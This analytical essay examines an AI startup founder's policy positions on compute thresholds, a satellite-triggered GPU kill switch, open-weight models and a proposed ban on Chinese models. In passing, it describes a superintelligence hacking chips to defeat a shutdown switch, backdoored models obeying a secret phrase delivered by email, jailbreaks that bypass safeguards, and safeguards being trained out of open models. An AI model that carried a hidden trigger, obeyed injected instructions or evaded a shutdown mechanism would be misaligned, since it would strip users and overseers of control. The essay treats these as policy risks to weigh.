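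He also expected researchers to find ways around the threshold, above all through better algorithms. Suppose a model with a dangerous skill takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, twice the threshold, and better methods halve that number every year. After one year, an equally dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations, and its developer no longer has to report it. After five years, it takes about 6 × 10²⁴, a sixteenth of the threshold. To keep up, the threshold would also have to halve every year. Labenz mentioned proposals for a falling threshold, but he thought it would be hard to win support for them because people don't like to accept rules for things that nobody has invented yet.

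A fixed threshold also becomes too strict as computation gets cheaper, because more companies can afford to train ordinary models above 10²⁶ operations, and they would all have to send in reports.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* says that accelerationists control his administration's AI policy and that he later considered an order punishing states that passed their own AI laws. He signed an order against such laws in December 2025, though an executive order can't repeal a state's statute.

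California Governor Gavin Newsom had already signed SB 53, a milder successor to the bill he had vetoed, in September 2025. The law makes the largest developers publish how they handle catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. Kleinman (2025), who runs American policy at the Future of Life Institute, called it "a landmark moment". In a press release from the California Senate, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman praised it for ensuring that people have information about the risks, which is again roughly Crivello's position.

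SB 53 keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. This addresses Crivello's 2023 objection that reinforcement learning was a likely loophole, but not his objection about better algorithms. The European Union's AI Act has the same weakness, though its threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵. With the computation needed for a given capability halving every year, the lower threshold lasts a little over three years longer.

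### A shutdown switch in every chip

Crivello doesn't believe that reports from AI companies will ever solve alignment. The measure he would "feel best about" is a kill switch in every data-centre GPU, the type of chip that trains and runs large models. He models it on the GPS receiver in a phone, which costs about a dollar and picks up signals from space. If each GPU had a similar receiver, a central authority could shut them all down with one broadcast signal. Laptops and phones would keep working because they don't contain these chips. They would eventually become as powerful as these chips, but he thought the scheme would give people a few more years to work on safety.

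He would like the switch to be automatic eventually, as the Soviet Union's nuclear retaliation system reportedly was, with detectors that would trigger it if an artificial superintelligence (ASI) went rogue. People would then be holding "a gun against the ASI's head".

He argues that governments could impose this because the industry depends on a few companies. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia in California designs the ones that AI companies mainly use. A regulator with power over any one of the three could demand the receiver. Crivello called Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to bomb data centres that defy an international ban "directionally correct" and the most extreme version of his own. Andreessen's essay cites Yudkowsky's proposal as proof that the movement is dangerous.

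Crivello concedes that he hadn't seen much research on the idea and didn't know how the detectors would work. He also said that they might go off too late, and that a superintelligence might hack the chips or the satellites first. He didn't raise a simpler problem, which is that GPS signals are very weak and barely reach indoors, so an operator could defeat the switch with some metal shielding. Shielding wouldn't defeat a chip that has to renew a licence periodically and stops working if it can't, because blocking its signals would prevent the renewal. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security proposed such licences in January 2024.

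Legislators have asked for much less. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling, would require exported AI chips to be able to confirm their location, but would not require a way to turn them off. Nvidia opposes kill switches outright. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that building them into chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile states.

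His warning applies especially to Crivello's version. A single signal that can stop every AI chip in the world would be an even better target for the attackers in his power-grid example, and the damage would grow as hospitals, banks and companies like Crivello's came to rely on those chips. The switch's owner could also abuse it. Crivello suggested that the United States could put the receivers in GPUs sold to China, whether China liked it or not. That would give other countries a strong reason to build their own chips, and the choke points would then disappear. It is also strange that Crivello, who thinks the state ruins everything it touches, proposes to give one office this much power. The licence idea deserves further work, but a worldwide off switch run by one government would create a large new danger to guard against another, and nobody knows whether it would work on a superintelligence.

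### An alignment project, and rules after a disaster

By June 2024, Crivello's first demand was an end to open releases of powerful models. Next was "a Manhattan project for alignment". He wanted to spend tens of billions of dollars on it, and perhaps require companies to spend as much money and computing power on alignment as they do on training. He suspected that more money would not help alignment very much, but thought the situation called for throwing "the kitchen sink" at it.

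In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on aligning superintelligence, or one unit for every four used for everything else. Crivello's rule would require much more, one for one. Companies could also easily cheat by relabeling ordinary development as alignment, because much of the work that makes a model do as its makers intend also makes it a better product.

Labenz objected that once governments were involved, the project's aim could easily drift from making AI safe to getting ahead of China. The original Manhattan Project succeeded in making a weapon. Crivello had cited it only to show that many researchers can work on secret material under controlled access, and he largely conceded the point about drift. He expected the politics to get ugly but still thought the project was worth it.

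He saw no alternative because he had concluded that AI companies "can't self regulate". OpenAI's alignment team had just fallen apart, and several people had left. Crivello, who had seen Uber hire about 800 people a month, thought OpenAI had meant its promise but that chaos and competition had then got in the way. In his view, a company in such a race acts rationally when it uses its computing power to make models more capable, so only an outside force can change what it does. He added that Altman had been inviting regulation. Within about two months OpenAI was opposing SB 1047, which undercuts his reading of Altman but supports his larger point that companies won't restrain themselves.

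Crivello had grown more pessimistic since the previous autumn, when he said of the safety side that "we're winning" and that sensible regulation was on its way. He now doubted that even the California bill would pass, and he expected governments to get serious only after a catastrophe, "a 9/11 of AI", which he prayed would not be too bad. SB 53, a modest measure, has since become law without a catastrophe, but the larger measures he wants, such as compulsory spending on alignment or switches in chips, may well require one. That ought to trouble a libertarian more than it seems to trouble him, because laws passed within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks gave the American government sweeping surveillance powers.

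## Open models, Chinese models and the company that depends on them

The first item on Crivello's list in June 2024 was for companies to stop publishing the weights of powerful models, a step that needed no new technology. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. Crivello calls models with published weights "open source", though "open-weight" is more accurate because developers rarely publish the training data too. He told The Cognitive Revolution that if he were going to chain himself to a company's gate, it would be Meta's, because Meta was giving away its Llama models.

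Two years later his own company was running on an open-weight model from China, and he wanted the United States to ban it.

### Why he wanted releases to stop

A company that finds a problem in a model can switch it off if it runs only on the company's own servers, but not once thousands of people have downloaded it. Crivello thought this was especially dangerous because nobody knows what a model can do when it comes out. His example was MedPrompt, a project in which Microsoft researchers got GPT-4 to beat models specially trained on medicine just by prompting it better. A company might release a model that looks harmless, and six months later someone might find the prompt that turns it into a superhuman hacker.

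He added that it was trivial to train the safeguards out of an open model, and that people were already sharing "uncensored" versions online. He saw little benefit to offset this risk. OpenAI let customers fine-tune its models (train them further on their own examples) without handing over the weights. Nobody can find flaws in a model by reading its weights, the way programmers can by reading open-source code.

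Labenz replied that people were learning to do that, and that they needed open models to practise on. Researchers outside the big companies were using Llama to study the circuits inside a model, and they couldn't use an older model like GPT-2 because it lacks the abilities they wanted to study. Crivello answered that vetted researchers could work on secret models, much as physicists worked on the Manhattan Project. That might work for a few hundred people, but it would shut out everyone else and let the companies or the government choose their own inspectors.

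His warning also set the threshold for danger too low. In November 2023 he told The Cognitive Revolution that if Llama 3 reached the level of GPT-4, it would be "too late". Open models passed that level long ago. He rates the DeepSeek model that Lindy uses as roughly equal to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is far stronger than GPT-4, and no catastrophe has followed. He is still right that nobody can recall a model after its release, and this matters more as models improve.

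Open models were already useful to Lindy then. In the same June 2024 conversation, Crivello said he used to worry that OpenAI would control an essential input and take all his profit, but that Llama, Claude, Gemini and the French developer Mistral had eased that worry. Mistral quotes him saying that its model, the first open one on Lindy's platform, cost "about 80% less than GPT3.5".

### From open models to Chinese ones

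By July 2026 Crivello was "undecided" about open models. He told The Cognitive Revolution that they might increase existential risk, but that this was no longer the crux of his position. He objected to Chinese frontier models, open or closed. He didn't explain the change, and it mostly doesn't address his earlier worry, because an American open model is as hard to recall and as easy to strip of its safeguards as a Chinese one.

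His view of China had also hardened. In 2023 he thought the United States and China could coordinate on AI. In June 2024 Labenz hoped the American government might slow AI development if China weren't a competitor. Crivello thought Google, Anthropic and OpenAI would race anyway. He said that even $10 trillion would be a cheap price for automating all knowledge work, and that investors would find the money. In 2026 he said "we don't want China to win the race to ASI" and that he wanted China put at a disadvantage.

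Crivello's views reversed only in part. In 2023 he was already willing to force China to accept shutdown switches or to stop selling it chips, and in 2026 he still expected self-interest to bring both sides to a deal.

The Trump administration was weighing similar measures. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* reports that officials had been considering since 2025 whether to put Chinese labs on a sanctions list, issue security warnings, and make American companies liable for the Chinese models they host. The release of Kimi K3 revived those efforts. According to Newcomer's *High stakes battle over China policy*, the Chinese model came out on 16 July 2026 and approached the best American models at a fraction of the cost.

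Most of the industry objected. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed a letter defending open-weight models, and more than 200 startups and investors wrote to the administration against a ban. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, said in Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) that a ban would "create an awful precedent". The United States had enacted no blanket ban by 28 July, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026).

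Crivello disagreed with most other founders, as he had over SB 1047. He was also an awkward ally for the other side, since he was among the executives publicly promoting Chinese models as a way to cut costs, according to a CNBC report quoted on Slashdot.

### His four grounds for a ban

In July 2026, Crivello published a blog post calling for the ban. He says people, including some famous venture capitalists, called him a "retard" fifty times for it, while others privately messaged him in support. He then defended the idea to Labenz, who disagreed with nearly all of it.

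**Distillation** means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Crivello says American companies spend billions of dollars building a model from human data, and Chinese companies spend at most hundreds of millions copying the result. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Fudan University (2026). Crivello has noticed that the open models he tests all behave a lot like Claude.

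Labenz found it strange to draw the moral line at Anthropic's terms of service. American companies had trained their models on everything they could find, presumably including China's digitised heritage, without asking anyone. They had then refused to sell Claude in China and lobbied against selling chips to the country. He thought Anthropic was free to block distillation, but he didn't see why the state should do it for the company.

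Crivello replied that human data is available to everyone, so training on it is fair competition, whereas distillation copies a finished product. He argued that if governments let companies copy drugs this way, people would have very cheap drugs but no new ones. Citing his time at Uber, he also said it is almost impossible to get justice against Chinese companies in court.

He is right that free copying weakens the incentive to invest. But a patent expires, and its owner must publish the invention to get it, while a company's terms of service carry neither condition. In a proposal quoted by Willison (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, the technology writer Ben Thompson would instead bar terms that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. A ban on Chinese models is also a poor remedy for copying, because it would cover models that had copied nothing, and labs that do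 copy Claude could continue and sell to the rest of the world.

When Crivello asked his own product what happened in Tiananmen Square, it refused to answer. He called Chinese models "the greatest instrument of foreign propaganda on American soil ever" and cited American laws on foreign-owned radio and TikTok as precedents.

The refusal is real, but it is easy to notice and apparently easy to remove. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* covers work on removing it by CTGT, a San Francisco company. CTGT's founder says officials worry more that widely used models could gradually bring Americans closer to Beijing's worldview. That is the better version of Crivello's argument, but he gave no example of such influence, and an assistant that mostly schedules meetings has few chances to exert it. He admits that his customers hardly ever ask about Tiananmen.

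Chinese models also work as agents, sending emails and changing records inside American companies, and Crivello doesn't want the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) to "run chunks of the American economy". Labenz pointed out that most American companies run Chinese models on American servers, so the developer can't alter them or turn them off. A developer might have trained in a hidden instruction, but Labenz thought researchers were getting good enough at finding those to keep the risk manageable. Crivello answered that nobody can yet tell what is inside a model, so it might obey anyone who uses a secret phrase known only to the CCP.

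His argument is strongest here. American hosting doesn't remove such a phrase, and an attacker could deliver it in an ordinary email to an agent that reads email. The models can also be insecure without any plot. In one evaluation that TechRepublic describes, testers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat safeguards, and a DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

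**Protecting American companies.** Crivello would keep Chinese models out even if they were honest and better than American ones, because he thinks a country needs its own AI industry for national security. Labenz answered that the American companies were doing fine. "That's fair," Crivello said, and called this the weakest of his four points.

It also clashes with what he says about government in general. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) warns that a ban could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. Crivello learned to hate that kind of protection from competition at Uber, but here he openly asks for it.

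### Insurance, or an "FAA for AI"

Labenz suggested audits and compulsory insurance in place of a ban. A company that ran on Claude might pay a low premium, while one that ran on DeepSeek might pay more to cover the unknowns. Companies could still use the cheap models, which the rest of the world wasn't going to give up anyway.

Crivello said he "would be down" with cleaning up Chinese models, but he asked who would do the work. It would benefit the whole country, but no single company would gain enough to pay for it. He said that he was immensely concerned about the Tiananmen answer as a citizen, but had little reason to fix it as a business owner. So he proposed an "FAA for AI", named after the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, to test retrained Chinese models and approve the ones it judged safe and "representative of American interest".

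This is a much softer position than the sweeping ban he had just defended, because it would let Chinese models in once someone had retrained them. It also assumes that too few private companies would do the retraining, which may not be true. The American search company Perplexity released a version of a DeepSeek model with the censorship trained out in February 2025, and CTGT is working on the same problem. The agency would be more useful for dealing with hidden instructions, where private companies have achieved less, but those are much harder to test for than a refusal to discuss Tiananmen. A libertarian should also be uneasy about letting an official decide whether a model's opinions are American enough.

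Labenz's last objection was that America and China may one day need to agree to slow AI down, and a ban would be another sign to China that America assumes the worst of it. Crivello replied that countries with vicious disagreements still make deals when it suits them. Many do, but his own reason for optimism in 2023 was that the players face each other repeatedly. That reasoning supports Labenz's objection, because in a repeated game each side remembers how the other behaved.

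### Whether he agrees with Anthropic

Crivello says his position is "exactly the same" as Anthropic's and that he has timestamped posts to prove he reached it first. But Dario Amodei, who published the company's view in *Our position on open-weights models* on 27 July 2026, disagrees with him on the main question.

Crivello and Amodei both want action against distillation and fear a Chinese lead, and neither wants to ban open models as a category. Amodei also wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. This is close to an FAA for AI, except that he would apply the same tests whatever country a model came from.

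But Amodei says he doesn't think banning American companies from using Chinese open models would be useful. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression, and he thinks whether American businesses use its models doesn't affect that risk. The most dangerous model might never be released. He also worries about terrorists and hackers, but they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so the ban wouldn't stop them. He would rather keep advanced chips out of China.

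His argument is a serious problem for Crivello, who wants to stop China from winning the race. Lindy's use of DeepSeek probably does little to help China win, because the weights are free and an American company hosts the model. Amodei says protecting American firms has never been his goal. Crivello partly acknowledges this difference when he says Anthropic "can't say that" and he can.

### Why Lindy uses the models he would ban

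Lindy used to run mainly on Claude. Crivello told NPR that the company was paying Anthropic more than it paid its two dozen or so employees (*American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, 2026). In June 2026 he announced that he had moved everything to DeepSeek. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek, saving millions*, he told CNBC that the move was "a matter of survival for the business" and that he would switch back if Anthropic cut its prices.

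Crivello said on the podcast that DeepSeek was about a hundred times cheaper, but he told NPR it was ten times cheaper, which better matches what Lindy saved. *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek*, by the Lindy engineer Škvorc, reports that costs fell by about 90 percent on the traffic the company moved. DeepSeek needs more attempts to finish a job, and its hosts are worse at caching (reusing work on text the model has already processed), both of which reduce the savings.

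Škvorc also qualifies the word "everything", saying that most of Lindy's traffic goes to DeepSeek v4 Flash through a provider called Atlas Cloud, but that Lindy still uses Claude Sonnet when a customer selects it or a task needs more intelligence. In late July 2026 Crivello said DeepSeek was still the default, though he was reconsidering it because Lindy Teammate needed a stronger model.

Crivello says he can't refuse these models while his competitors use them, and calls this a coordination problem. Suppose Lindy and one rival each start with a score of 4. A company that switches to DeepSeek alone takes 3 points of profit from the other. If both switch, they compete the savings away and profits return to where they started. Each switch also takes 1 point from both owners, because as citizens they dislike what it does to the country.

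| | Rival stays on Claude | Rival switches to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| **Lindy stays on Claude** | Lindy 4, rival 4 | Lindy 0, rival 6 |
| **Lindy switches to DeepSeek** | Lindy 6, rival 0 | Lindy 2, rival 2 |

Lindy does better by switching whether the rival stays (6 instead of 4) or switches (2 instead of 0). The same is true for the rival, so both switch and end up with 2, although both would prefer 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A ban gets both companies back to 4 by removing the option to switch, and it is not hypocritical to use DeepSeek while asking for one.

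The argument depends on the numbers, though. If each company could keep more than 2 points of the savings when both switched, both would be better off on DeepSeek and a ban would hurt them. The table also leaves out customers, who get cheaper products. Some founders also refuse to switch. Jon Gordner, who runs the startup Comment.io, told NPR that he stays with American models because fixing a cheaper model's mistakes would take weeks.

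Still, the ban would hurt Crivello's own business by raising Lindy's costs and helping Anthropic, which now sells a rival to Teammate. His support for it is therefore good evidence that he means what he says. This makes his case for the ban more credible than his claim that the danger lies in models and not in products like Lindy, a claim he admitted was self-serving.

### The layers around the model

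That claim is also hard to reconcile with how he has described Lindy's work. In 2023 he said that engineering outside the model could turn GPT-4 into AGI. In June 2024 he said Lindy was building layers of this kind around the model, including memory, planning and checks, and that they could make GPT-4 "roughly as capable as GPT-5". He had just predicted that GPT-5 would surprise people, and a few months earlier he had predicted that it would be a seed AI, one able to improve itself. If the layers make a model that much more capable, the companies that build them add to the danger. In 2026 he explained Lindy's memory design in detail on the podcast and said he hoped people would copy it.

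His best defence is that this is a reason to regulate models. Layers can only draw out abilities that a model already has. Layers, like applications in general, also have too many builders for a government to inspect. Lindy's early failures also suggest that he overrated the layers.

He can add that some layers make AI easier to control. Lindy intercepts an agent's proposed action and has the model check it before the agent carries it out. Introducing him on The Cognitive Revolution in June 2025, Labenz said Crivello expects this kind of software to keep helping people understand and direct AI even after AGI. This is a fair defence of the checks, but it doesn't cover memory and planning, which mainly make an agent more capable. Regulators should therefore start with the models, but Lindy still bears some responsibility for what it adds to them.

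### Faster progress without alignment

In the July 2026 conversation, Crivello said that takeoff had begun and nobody had solved alignment. Minutes later he defended the ban, arguing that cheap copies take money from the companies at the frontier and so slow innovation. He said many "doomers" he knows support open models because of that slowdown. Labenz briefly took their side, wondering whether he should welcome anything that slowed the leading companies somewhat. Crivello agreed that AI was upsetting everyone's old political categories, then repeated his support for the ban.

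His remark about innovation can be read as addressed to people who want faster progress, whatever he wants himself. A stronger reply would be that a country with a long lead can slow down and still stay ahead. If Chinese labs can copy each American model within months, no American company dares to pause, but a company with a two-year lead could spend one of those years on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar argument in the essay that kept Crivello awake one night in 2024.

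But Crivello argued that year that American companies would race each other even if China disappeared, and that they could not regulate themselves. On that view, they would use a longer lead to build stronger models sooner. The ban would make sense as a safety measure only if rules also forced American companies to use the extra time for alignment, and he included no such rules in his four grounds for it.
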